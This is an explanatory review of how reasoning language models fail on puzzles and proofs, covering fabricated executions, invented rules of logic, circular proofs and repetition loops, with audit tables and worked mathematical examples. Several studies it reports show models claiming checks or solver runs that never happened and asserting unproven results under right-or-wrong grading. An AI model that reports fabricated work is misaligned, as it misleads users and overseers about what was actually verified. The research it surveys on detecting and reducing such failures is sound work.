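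Zhao and colleagues examined how three reasoning models from early 2025 failed on 80 of these puzzles, 20 of each kind except the simplest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the errors, and a human expert checked 10% of the cases. A "logic error" is a slip in a mostly honest step-by-step attempt. In a "fabricated execution", the response reports an intermediate result or a check that is not real. An "invented shortcut" is a rule of logic that does not exist, and is the closest of the three to a fabricated theorem. A response could receive several labels, and the table gives shares of all responses, including correct ones.

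| Model | Puzzle | Logic error | Fabricated execution | Invented shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Make all clauses true | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Make as many true as possible | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | Minimal set to remove | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| o3-mini | Minimal conflicting set | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Make all clauses true | 35% | 60% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Make as many true as possible | 15% | 25% | 0% |
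| QwQ-32B | Minimal set to remove | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | Minimal conflicting set | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Make all clauses true | 20% | 65% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Make as many true as possible | 10% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Minimal set to remove | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Minimal conflicting set | 35% | 70% | 30% |

A fourth label, for loops, applied to none of the responses. Fabricated execution was by far the most common label, applying to 45% of all responses for o3-mini, 70% for QwQ-32B and 76% for DeepSeek-R1. Invented shortcuts were rare except in DeepSeek-R1's answers to the last two kinds of puzzle.

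Zhao and colleagues measured difficulty by how many times a standard solving program had to choose a value and try it. From the easiest third of the puzzles to the hardest, the share of responses with a fabricated execution or an invented shortcut rose from 10.3% to 69.2% for o3-mini, from 51.7% to 100% for QwQ-32B and from 65.5% to 88.5% for DeepSeek-R1. These are shares of all responses, and models fail more often on harder puzzles, so the percentages would rise even if fabrication made up a constant part of the failures. They therefore don't quite show what Zhao and colleagues conclude, that fabrication makes up a growing part of the failures as puzzles get harder. The percentages also correspond to groups of only 29, 25 and 26 puzzles with all four kinds pooled, so the hardest group may contain more of the hardest kinds.

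The label "fabricated execution" is also very broad. It covers responses that claim to have run a solver when the model had none, which Zhao and colleagues did observe. But it also covers responses that wrongly state that a clause is true, which could be an ordinary misreading, so the table probably overstates how often the models made up a check.

The instructions required a string of ones and zeros, with no option to answer "I don't know". A model without a solution could only guess, as in the right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The audit didn't include a version that penalised wrong answers or let the models abstain, so we can't tell how much of the fabrication came from the marking.

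### How a false step survives in the trace

A reasoning model can reconsider an earlier claim, which ought to catch some of these errors. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, examined how well this works on 1,515 questions about internet standards, a field in which published documents settle every fact. On questions without planted errors, the traces behind wrong answers averaged 9.3 explicit reflections and 27.9 phrases such as "but wait", compared with 4.4 and 12.7 in the traces behind correct answers. The reconsideration often strengthened the false claim by adding an unsupported assumption in its favour. The wrong final answers were about a third as long as the correct ones, so someone who read just the answer would probably see little of this doubt.

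Harder questions could produce both more hesitation and more errors, so these counts don't show that reflection does harm. In a more informative experiment, Lu and colleagues inserted a correction into a faulty trace and let the model continue from there. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% reversed the wrong outcome. Edits near the start had more effect than later ones.

A model may have a better chance of recovering from a false claim in a proof than from one about internet standards. A false lemma can lead to an absurd result, such as 1 = 0 in the example with fₙ, which signals an earlier error. But many false claims never produce such a signal, as in the quantum field theory proof that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee checked.

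Lu and colleagues also planted errors in 863 questions. The model consistently gave a hallucinated answer to 484 and consistently rejected the error in only 92. In some reasoning traces, it identified the error but then made up further facts to support it. The requests to prove false statements may have had a similar effect.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of the same process inside a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read a provisional prediction of the next token from each. Sun and colleagues scored every step of a reasoning trace by how much the predictions from certain late layers differed from the final layer's prediction. They interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching and a very high score as overthinking.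 In traces with errors, the scores varied more in the early steps, and later steps gave more weight to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores.

They conclude that the model returns to its faulty steps and builds on them. However, their measure picks out earlier steps by score, not by whether they are wrong, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. The edited traces are stronger evidence that an early error tends to persist.

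### A model told not to invent theorems

If models assert results instead of admitting gaps partly because of how people set the task, a different instruction might help. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (Kulkarni, Chakraborty and Bagga, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.1 on two problems about graceful graphs, and one of the prompts told it not to invent results or authors. A graph with m edges is graceful if one can label its vertices with different whole numbers from 0 to m so that the differences along the edges are 1, 2, …, m, each exactly once. The line graph of a graph G has a vertex for every edge of G, and it joins two vertices when the corresponding edges of G share an endpoint.

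The first problem was whether the line graph of a graph that is not graceful must be graceful. It need not be, and a ring of five vertices is a counterexample. The rises and falls in the labels cancel around the ring, so the differences between neighbouring labels must add up to an even number. A graceful labelling would need the differences 1 to 5, which add up to 15, so the ring is not graceful. Its line graph is another ring of five, so that is not graceful either. ChatGPT 5.1 also found a counterexample, and an expert in graph theory confirmed its proof.

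The second problem was the converse, whether G must be graceful if its line graph is. Kulkarni and colleagues describe this as open. Over eight prompts, the model suggested strategies, attempted a proof, acknowledged that its argument was incomplete and did not claim a solution. The expert found no invented theorems in either conversation.

It is hard to say how much the instruction contributed, because there was no run without it. The first prompt also included a survey of known results, which gave the model reliable material to draw on. It called the problem "unsolved", which suggested that failure was likely, whereas an exam question suggests that success is likely. There were also only two conversations. If the model invented a theorem in half of all such conversations, two in a row without an invented theorem would still happen a quarter of the time.

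The second problem is also easier than its description suggests, at least if the graph may consist of separate pieces. The answer is then no, and a graph made up of a triangle and a separate edge is a counterexample. Its line graph is a triangle and a separate vertex, which is graceful with labels 0, 1 and 3 on the triangle and 2 on the vertex. The original graph is not graceful. It has four edges and five vertices, so it must use every label from 0 to 4, and some edge must join 0 to 4. If this is the separate edge, the triangle has labels 1, 2 and 3, and the difference 1 occurs twice. If it is a side of the triangle, the third corner is 1, 2 or 3, and each choice also repeats a difference.

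Kulkarni and colleagues may have meant connected graphs, but their problem statement doesn't require connectedness. They note that the model did not search for counterexamples. Admitting a gap was better than inventing a proof, but the model may have given up on a question that a few minutes of checking small graphs would have settled.

### Rewards for leaving a gap open

Changing what tests and training reward could affect every answer a model gives, whereas an instruction affects only one conversation. Kalai and his co-authors focus on tests in the 2026 version of the OpenAI argument, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They propose "open rubric" evaluations, which state the penalty for a wrong answer. A tester can then vary the penalty to see whether a model abstains more often when it is higher. They suggest adapting the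 best-known tests in this way because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

For proofs, the effect of such a rule depends on how often the grader passes wrong ones. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and an openly incomplete one earns 0, but the grader gives some wrong proofs the full point. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, submitting its proof has a higher expected score than admitting a gap only if the grader passes more than 69% of wrong proofs. With a penalty of 1 point, that threshold falls to 37.5%. A heavy penalty can therefore make up for a fairly lenient grader, although it will also discourage models from submitting correct proofs that they doubt.

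Penalties also work only as well as a model can estimate its own chance of being right. If a model is 95% sure of a false lemma, it will expect to score best by asserting it, even when a mistake loses 3 points. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their correctness. But Lu and colleagues found hesitation in faulty traces, which suggests that models have some signal of doubt that training could use.

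Sun and colleagues blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, and propose adding a reward for each step based on their layer score. They report better accuracy than with the standard method. But the score measures a pattern of activity inside the model that they associate with careful reasoning, and a step can score well without being valid.

Right-or-wrong rewards can help, because a model that can solve a problem has no gap to admit. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct mainly with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on the puzzles that ask for values making every clause true rose from 12.9% to 70.8%, but its accuracy on the same kind of puzzle told as a story about cookies fell from 4.4% to 0.6%. Their error audit didn't include the trained model, so it is unclear whether its remaining wrong answers contained more or fewer fabricated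 checks.

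## Proofs that assume their conclusion

A model that is missing a step can also fill the gap by assuming the statement it has to prove. Looking up the theorems in such a proof, or testing its lemmas on small numbers, may not expose the error, because every statement in the proof can be true.

A dependency graph makes the definition exact. This diagram has an arrow from each statement in the proof to the statements that justify it. Axioms, definitions and the hypotheses of the problem need no justification, so no arrows leave them. A cited theorem has arrows to whatever its own proof uses, even though that proof is not on the page. A proof is circular if following the arrows from the claim can lead back to the claim. The earlier circle between Euclid's lemma and unique factorisation has two arrows.

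### Arguments that only look circular

A proof by induction can seem to assume what it proves, but it isn't circular because each case depends only on a smaller one. To show that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a solution assumes this for n, adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, and gets (n + 1)². The statement for 5 therefore depends on the statement for 4, and so on down to 1, where the sum is 1. If each case depended on the next larger one instead, the argument still wouldn't be circular, but it would prove nothing because it would never reach a case that could be checked directly.

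A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of the claim. The usual proof that √2 is irrational supposes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms and shows that a and b would both have to be even, which is impossible. The proof would be circular only if it used the claim to reach the contradiction, as in "suppose √2 = a/b; this cannot be, because √2 is irrational."

Textbooks also show that three conditions A, B and C are equivalent by proving that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A. Here the claims are the three implications, and each has its own proof that doesn't use the other two.

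A loop in a reasoning trace is a different problem, since a circular proof has a last line and looks finished.

### A circle in one sentence

One problem in *QEDBench* concerned automorphisms of Q(√5), the set of all numbers a + b√5 with a and b rational. An automorphism is a one-to-one map φ from this set onto itself that respects addition and multiplication, so φ(x + y) = φ(x) + φ(y) and φ(xy) = φ(x)φ(y). One example sends a + b√5 to a − b√5. Every automorphism, including this one, leaves every rational number unchanged.

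OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a 2025 model that can search the web, stated this fact in its proof with a sentence that began "By extension, it fixes every rational number". The expert who graded the proof objected that the model was "assuming that φ(q)=q in order to show that φ(q)=q" and gave it half marks. A correct argument takes four steps.

1. φ(0) = φ(0 + 0) = φ(0) + φ(0), so φ(0) = 0.
2. φ(1) = φ(1 × 1) = φ(1)², so φ(1) is 0 or 1. It can't be 0, because φ already sends 0 to 0 and is one-to-one. So φ(1) = 1.
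3. A positive whole number n is a sum of n ones, so φ(n) = n. Since φ(n) + φ(−n) = φ(0) = 0, it follows that φ(−n) = −n.
4. A rational number q is a fraction m/n of whole numbers, so nq = m. Applying φ to both sides gives φ(n)φ(q) = φ(m), which by Step 3 means nφ(q) = m. So φ(q) = m/n = q.

A circular version of the proof goes wrong at Step 4. The earlier steps cover only whole numbers, and the equation nq = m extends the result to fractions. A solution that skips this equation might write φ(m/n) = φ(m)φ(1/n) = m × 1/n, "because φ fixes 1/n". But 1/n is itself a rational number, so the line assumes a case of the claim, and when m is 1 it assumes exactly the case it has to prove.

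The model's sentence may have been compressed rather than circular. If the proof had just dealt with the whole numbers, "by extension" could be shorthand for Step 4, which many textbooks leave to the reader. *QEDBench* prints only the sentence's opening words, which fit both readings. But the expert had the whole sentence and objected to the reason it gave, not to its brevity, which makes the circular reading more likely. A compressed step omits a justification that a grader can supply from the earlier steps, while a circular step uses the claim to justify itself.

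One extra line repairs the proof in either case, but the difference affects the mark. The experts' rubric gives 0.9 out of 1 when a solution doesn't fully explain a finer point, and 0.5 for a medium-sized error that affects later steps. This error could easily affect later steps, because any step that rewrites φ(a + b√5) as a + bφ(√5) depends on φ fixing the rationals.

The prompt for models with web access encouraged them to check their lemmas by searching. A search would have confirmed the well-known fact that automorphisms fix the rationals, but it would not have shown that the proof gave a bad reason for it.

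### The triangle inequality and a borrowed fact

Guo and colleagues open their paper with a circular proof of the triangle inequality, AB + BC > AC for any triangle ABC, generated by the May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The proof starts from the claim that the segment AC is the shortest path from A to C, which it describes as "a fundamental axiom in Euclidean geometry". It then concludes that the path through B must be longer because it is a detour. But the path through B has length AB + BC, so the claim that it is longer than AC is the triangle inequality itself. The model judge's objection was that in most axiom systems the shortest-path property is a theorem, and often a consequence of the triangle inequality.

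Euclid proves that AB + BC > AC without mentioning shortest paths. He extends AB beyond B to a point D with BD = BC, so AD = AB + BC. Triangle BCD has two equal sides, so its angles at C and D are equal. Angle ACD contains angle BCD, so it is larger than the angle at D. In triangle ACD, the longer side lies opposite the larger angle, so AD > AC.

Whether Gemini's proof is circular depends on what the course assumes. Some school textbooks accept the shortest-path property as a basic fact and derive the triangle inequality from it, much as Gemini did. In such a course the property needs no proof, so the argument is not circular. The problem did not name any axioms, so the example is less clear-cut than its place at the front of the paper suggests.

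Their other example, by the same model, is more clearly circular. A sequence B starts at 1 and changes by a fixed nonzero amount d at each step. The problem was to prove that B contains all the terms of some infinite geometric sequence exactly when d is rational. In the first half of its proof, the model assumed that B contains such a sequence and deduced that d is positive and rational. In the second half, it had to show that B contains such a sequence, assuming only that d is rational. But it reused its earlier conclusion that d is positive, which it had derived by assuming that the geometric sequence exists.

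This circular reasoning is also easy to remove. The model cited the wrong source for a fact that follows from the problem statement. The problem stated that 1 is the smallest number in the two sequences together, and the second term of B is 1 + d, so d can't be negative.

### How common circular proofs are

The judge labelled an average of 5% of the ten original models' failures as circular reasoning, or roughly 70 proofs out of about 1,400. The share ranged from 3% for o4-mini and Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro to 8% for o1. When GPT-5 marked the same models' proofs, it applied most of the other labels more often than Gemini had but labelled only 3% as circular, or roughly 35 proofs.

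Both figures are low next to the 28% for hidden assumptions, but they cover only proofs that failed. If a judge overlooks a circular argument and finds nothing else wrong, the proof passes and isn't counted. This is a real possibility, because all seven model judges in *QEDBench* missed the circularity in the proof about Q(√5). The triangle example suggests that the judge may also sometimes have applied the label to a step that a course would allow, which would make the figures too high.

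Guo and colleagues also split the shares by difficulty. From the easiest of four levels to the hardest, the averages were 6%, 10%, 5% and 3%. The 10% is largely due to the May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose share was 31% of a small number of failures, so the pattern is weak. If it is real, it may be because the easier problems include basic facts, such as that a tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius. Few results come before such a fact in a course, and many later ones depend on it, so a model has more chances to cite a result that depends on the claim it is proving.

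### Circles through citations and restatements

A solution can be circular because it cites a theorem whose proof relies on the statement to be proved. Rolle's theorem states that if a function f is continuous from a to b, has a derivative at every point in between and takes the same value at both ends, then its derivative is 0 somewhere in between. The mean value theorem drops the condition that f(a) = f(b) and states that the derivative equals (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) somewhere in between. A solution can therefore "prove" Rolle's theorem in one line by citing the mean value theorem, because this fraction is 0 when f(a) = f(b). This is circular if the mean value theorem was itself proved from Rolle's theorem, as in the usual proof.

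A proof of Rolle's theorem that cites the mean value theorem is usually circular. The mean value theorem's hypotheses hold, and nearly every first calculus course includes it, but its standard proof applies Rolle's theorem to the difference between f and the straight line through the end points of its graph. Using L'Hôpital's rule to find the limit of (sin x)/x at 0 has the same problem, because the rule requires the derivative of sine, which most courses derive from that limit.

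Textbooks avoid circular proofs by using only earlier results in each proof. A grader with the textbook can accept any result that comes before the claim and needs to look closely only at those that come after it. But a model has learned from many textbooks that order the same theorems differently. It could combine one book's step from A to B with another's step from B to A, each valid in its own book. This would explain some circular proofs, but neither *QEDBench* nor Guo and colleagues tested it.

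Guo and colleagues also count a proof as circular if its premise is equivalent to its conclusion. This test is too broad. Rolle's theorem and the mean value theorem each follow easily from the other, but the textbook proof of the mean value theorem from Rolle's theorem is not circular, because Rolle's theorem has a separate proof. That proof uses the fact that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a highest and a lowest value. A premise equivalent to the conclusion makes a proof circular only if the premise has no such independent proof and is not an axiom of the course. For some two thousand years, mathematicians trying to prove Euclid's parallel postulate repeatedly made this mistake by relying on statements equivalent to it, such as the existence of triangles with the same shape but different sizes.

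The phrase "it suffices to show" can introduce a statement equivalent to the claim without anyone noticing. Suppose the task is to prove that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) for positive a and b. A solution might begin, "It suffices to show that a + b ≥ 2√(ab)." This step is valid but makes no progress, because it only multiplies the claim by 2. The solution can finish properly by expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, which gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0. If it instead finishes with "which holds by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means", it assumes what it was asked to prove, because that inequality is the claim. A reader can easily catch this in a two-line proof, but it is harder to see when half a page of algebra separates the claim from its restatement.

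### Why checking each sentence is not enough

A circular proof can pass a sentence-by-sentence check of whether each statement is true and follows from the reason given. Consider the argument that 7 is odd because 8 is even, and 8 is even because 7 is odd. Both statements are true, and each follows from the other because consecutive integers have opposite parity. An argument with the same structure says that 7 is even because 8 is odd, and 8 is odd because 7 is even. This second argument fails the check only because its statements are false, and the first gives no more support to its claim.

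The same applies to Q(√5). A correct proof and a circular one can both state that φ fixes 1, the whole numbers and the fractions, and differ only in the reason they give for the fractions. *QEDBench* describes model judges as treating a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements", without checking how the statements fit together. Because the two proofs contain almost the same statements, a judge that works this way could miss the circularity.

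A more reliable method is to keep a list of what the proof has established so far and check that each new line uses only what is on the list. When the proof about Q(√5) reaches the fractions, the list covers only whole numbers, so the reader can see immediately that the argument is circular. For the sequence problem, the list must also record the assumption behind each entry, because the model had shown that d is positive only on the assumption that B contains a geometric sequence. The list doesn't help with the one-line proof of Rolle's theorem, where the reader has to look up how the course proves the mean value theorem.

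## Reasoning that repeats without reaching an answer

A model stuck in a loop may run out of space before it writes any solution. The easiest loops to find repeat the same words. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. When they loosened the rule to any string of 10 tokens that occurred 10 times, the share of responses counted as looping rose from 4% to 49% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that repeated an algebraic expression for good reason.

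A model can also repeat the same reasoning in different words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) defines a loop by its meaning, as a repeated return to an approach the model has already ruled out. It reports such loops in a substantial share of failed attempts at the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. These loops are harder to count than repeated text because someone has to decide whether two passages make the same point.

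### Two traces from a small model

Pipis and colleagues print long extracts from two traces by OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its developers trained it to imitate traces written by the much larger QwQ-32B. In this method, called distillation, the smaller model is the student and the larger one is the teacher. Both traces come from greedy decoding on problems from the 2025 AIME.

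The first problem splits the letters A to L at random into six pairs. Each pair forms a word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

No two of the letters H to L can be paired, because their word would come after every word containing G. So each of these five letters needs a partner from A to G. There are two cases.

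1. G is one of the partners. There are 5 choices for the letter it joins and 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 ways to match the other four letters with letters from A to F. The two letters left over form the last pair. This gives 1,800 pairings, and G's word always comes last.
2. G is not one of the partners, so it joins a letter from A to F. The last word then starts with F, so it contains G only if it is FG. The letters H to L can match with A to E in 120 ways.

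Altogether, 1,920 of the 10,395 possible pairings work, a probability of 128/693.

The model started with the correct formula for the total number of pairings. It then explained several times how to put two letters in order and reworded the question. When it turned to the pairs containing G, it went back to sorting letters and never got past variations on "the word is the two letters in order". Most of these sentences are true, so checking them one at a time would reveal little, but none of them helps answer the question.

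The second problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The digits add up to 36, so the number is divisible by 11 only if the digits in the odd positions add up to 18 and those in the even positions do too. The model derived this, but it then fixed the last digit, E, and required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18 instead of 18 − E. That would make E zero, which is not one of the digits.

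The model identified the contradiction and started again, but it repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction about five more times. It left this loop only by making a different mistake, and then got stuck again while listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. It had already found all three sets but kept rechecking them.

Pipis and colleagues also cut the traces off near the points where the model got stuck and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. In the letters problem, all five of the student's greedy continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. In the digits problem, the teacher got past the first contradiction in all 50 continuations and the student in 19. The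 difficulty of continuing from those points therefore does not fully explain the student's trouble.

### How often models loop on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues ran nine reasoning models from 2025 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, with 20 responses per problem. All nine looped at temperature zero. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, the 7-billion-parameter version in 10% and their teacher model in 4%. Qwen models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion.

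Harder problems usually led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and in 13% of those to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." Since they solved more of the easy problems, they had more chances to get stuck this way.

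Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning, because a student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher does. They propose two ways imperfect copying could produce loops.

### When the right step is harder to learn than a repeat

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every proof. The right step varies from proof to proof. Suppose also that the student can't tell which of five possible steps fits this one.

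Training rewards the student for giving high probability to what the teacher wrote. If the five situations are equally common and the student can't distinguish them, it does best by matching the overall frequencies, giving the restatement a probability of 0.3 and each of the five steps 0.7/5 = 0.14. The restatement is then the most likely choice, although the teacher usually made progress. Greedy decoding therefore picks it every time, as long as the repetition doesn't change the probabilities. With only two possible steps, each would get 0.35 and greedy decoding would move on, so loops in this example require at least three possible steps.

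A higher temperature stops the endless repetition but doesn't help the student identify the right step. In one example, repeating has a probability of 0.3 and each of five alternatives has a probability of 0.14. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the chance of repeating is 0.09/(0.09 + 5 × 0.0196), or 48%.

| Temperature | Chance of repeating | Chance of the right step |
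|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% |

The student's chance of taking the right step stays below one in six at any temperature. If every wrong step eventually leads back to the same point, a student at temperature 1 needs about seven attempts on average, while the teacher needs about 1.4. This would explain why the student models in the AIME tests still wrote longer traces than their teacher at temperatures where the loops had mostly disappeared.

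Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that they trained from scratch to find routes. In each puzzle, a start point leads to a junction where five paths of equal length branch off, one of them to the goal. The model receives a scrambled list of the connections. In the training examples, the route moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at every point and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the junction is hard, because choosing the right path there requires looking ahead to where each one ends, while every other point has just one way forward.

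Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, the model learned which path to take at the junction and almost stopped looping.

In another version, the training examples sometimes included a wrong path before returning. Accuracy then rose to 72.25% at temperature 1, but the average route was 67.4 tokens long, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly. Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after a reader found an error in how they had handled padding in the training data, and these are the corrected figures.

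### When every restart repeats the same mistake

The second explanation applies even when no step is hard. In another version of the route puzzle, the training examples show one of the five paths being picked at random and followed to the end, with a return to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 20% at the junction. The trained model gave some paths slightly more and others slightly less, and it tended to favour the same paths each time it came back.

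Greedy decoding makes a model follow even a small preference every time. If one path has a probability of 22% and the others have 19.5% each, the model always takes the 22% path, even after that path has failed to lead to the goal. In the experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal in 44.43% of tests, and the most-visited path in each route averaged 11.84 visits. At the higher temperatures tested, accuracy rose to about 99%.

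The model's preference for one path at the junction seems to come at least partly from what it learned, and not only from copying what it has just written. Greedy decoding never takes the model's second choice there, so the model has not just written that path down, but the second choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits.

The student's repeated mistake about the digit E looks similar. The student made progress after each restart but always made the same wrong choice. The match isn't perfect, because the teacher nearly always avoided that choice, whereas in the experiment all the choices were equally good. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that several causes may operate at once in a real trace and that they can't yet separate them.

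### Why long loops are hard to leave

Neither explanation accounts for a loop that lasts thousands of tokens when the program picks each token with some randomness. If the chance of repeating stayed at 48%, ten repeats in a row would happen about once in 1,600 attempts. But in both OpenThinker traces, the probability of the most likely next token climbed towards 1 once the final loop began.

A small increase in the chance of each further repetition can make a loop much more likely to survive many repetitions. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) treats the chance that a loop survives as the product of the chances of each further repetition. If each repetition has a 99% chance of following the last, the loop has a 37% chance of surviving 100 more. If each has a 99.99% chance, the loop has a 99% chance of surviving that long.

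The growing confidence could come from passages in the training text that repeat themselves many times. A model trained on them will predict that a repeated passage will go on repeating. Pipis and colleagues tested this in their first route experiment by making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop between the start and the junction. This made little difference at the beginning of a route, but once the model had returned to the start a few times, the probability of another return rose towards 1 in most routes. At a temperature of 0.2, in the version without exploration, the average number of returns rose from 6 to 34.

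The digits problem suggests that a confused trace can cause a stronger model to get stuck too. All five of the teacher's greedy continuations got stuck when they started from the point where the student kept rechecking its three sets, although the teacher had no trouble continuing from the earlier point.

### Loops on tasks chosen to cause them

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase to mean loops in the text of a trace, not proofs that assume their conclusion. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks designed to make models loop. Three of the seven kinds of task are long calculations, such as a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles that require careful bookkeeping, such as working out which members of a group are lying. The instructions tell the model to go step by step without skipping anything.

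Duan and colleagues distinguish statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat, from numerical loops, in which a group of digits repeats. Among open models run at a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the highest rate of statement loops, at 44.86% of runs. The rate was about 1% or less in most of the closed models, which were run at their default settings. Among the closed models reached through a developer's service, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had the highest rate, at 4.86% with its reasoning mode on. Numerical loops were more common in these models, ranging from 4.43% for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning to 19.43% for MiMo-V2-Flash without it.

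The numerical rates may include some correct answers. Duan and colleagues count repeated digits as a loop if there are more than 500 of them, reasoning that no task asks for that many. But one of their sample tasks asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros and counts as a loop. They don't report how many tasks have this problem.

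These rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On the 2025 AIME, each of the same models looped in at most 10% of runs at these settings. Zhao and colleagues included a label for loops in their audit of logic puzzles but never needed it.

### What sets off a statement loop

Duan and colleagues argue that statement loops begin when a model can't find a solution but doesn't stop. Their example from Qwen3-32B is slightly different, because the model found two consistent answers to a puzzle about who is lying. In the puzzle, twelve people, A to L, each make a claim about the others. Five people tell the truth in one answer and four in the other.

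Both answers are correct. J claims that A and B are both truthful, but A calls B a liar, so J must be lying. The same kind of reasoning shows who is lying among everyone except A, B, C, D, F, I and L, and those seven depend only on whether L is truthful. L claims that at least eight people are lying. If L is truthful, eight people are lying, and if L is lying, only seven are, so both cases are consistent.

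After finding two answers, the model argued that such puzzles typically have a single solution, concluded "I must have made a mistake" and tried another approach, which led to the same two answers. It then repeated the passage. The model kept doubting a correct result because the question had implied a unique answer.

Another example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In this version, disk 1 must move exactly once. If disk 1 is the smallest, it starts on top and must go straight to the final rod, where no other disk can be placed on top of it. If it is the largest, disk 2 needs at least two moves but is allowed only one. Either way, the puzzle has no solution. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, suggested that the puzzle was impossible but carried on because the instructions were to move the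 disks. Some of the loops in LoopBench may therefore reflect flawed puzzles as well as weak reasoning.

Duan and colleagues also looked for changes inside two models around the start of a loop. Shortly before the text began to repeat, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent, and the sentences were already similar in meaning. Attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it predicts the next one, also shifted towards these words.

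Once a loop starts, a different pattern of attention may help keep it going. The models gave most weight to the first tokens and the most recent ones, a pattern Duan and colleagues call a V shape. As repeated text makes up more of the recent tokens, the model increasingly bases its predictions on its own repetitions. This fits the rising confidence in the OpenThinker traces. But the evidence comes mostly from comparing traces with and without loops, so the unusual attention could be a result of the looping rather than its cause.

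### Whether size and distillation matter

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less and that distilled models loop more than the models they were distilled from. Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation, and conclude that loops come from the way models generate text, not from limited capacity. The results in their tables account for part of the disagreement. The table below shows the share of LoopBench runs with each kind of loop at three temperatures. At higher temperatures, the settings also let the model choose from more candidate words.

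| Model | Statement loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 | Numerical loops at 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61% / 45% / 4% | 31% / 17% / 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45% / 37% / 2% | 30% / 19% / 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% / 36% / 2% | 21% / 14% / 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% / 10% / 2% | 25% / 19% / 9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% / 5% / 1% | 30% / 22% / 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8% / 4% / 1% | 33% / 26% / 18% |
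| Phi-4-reasoning | 33% / 13% / 9% | 20% / 28% / 39% |

At a temperature of 0.6, statement loops fall from 10% to 4% as Qwen3 models get larger, while numerical loops rise from 19% to 26%. The combined rate therefore stays close to 30% at all three sizes. Pipis and colleagues measured loops on contest problems, which don't call for hundreds of digits, so their results are better compared with the statement loops. These mostly decline with size in both Qwen families, although the drop from 14 to 32 billion parameters is small.

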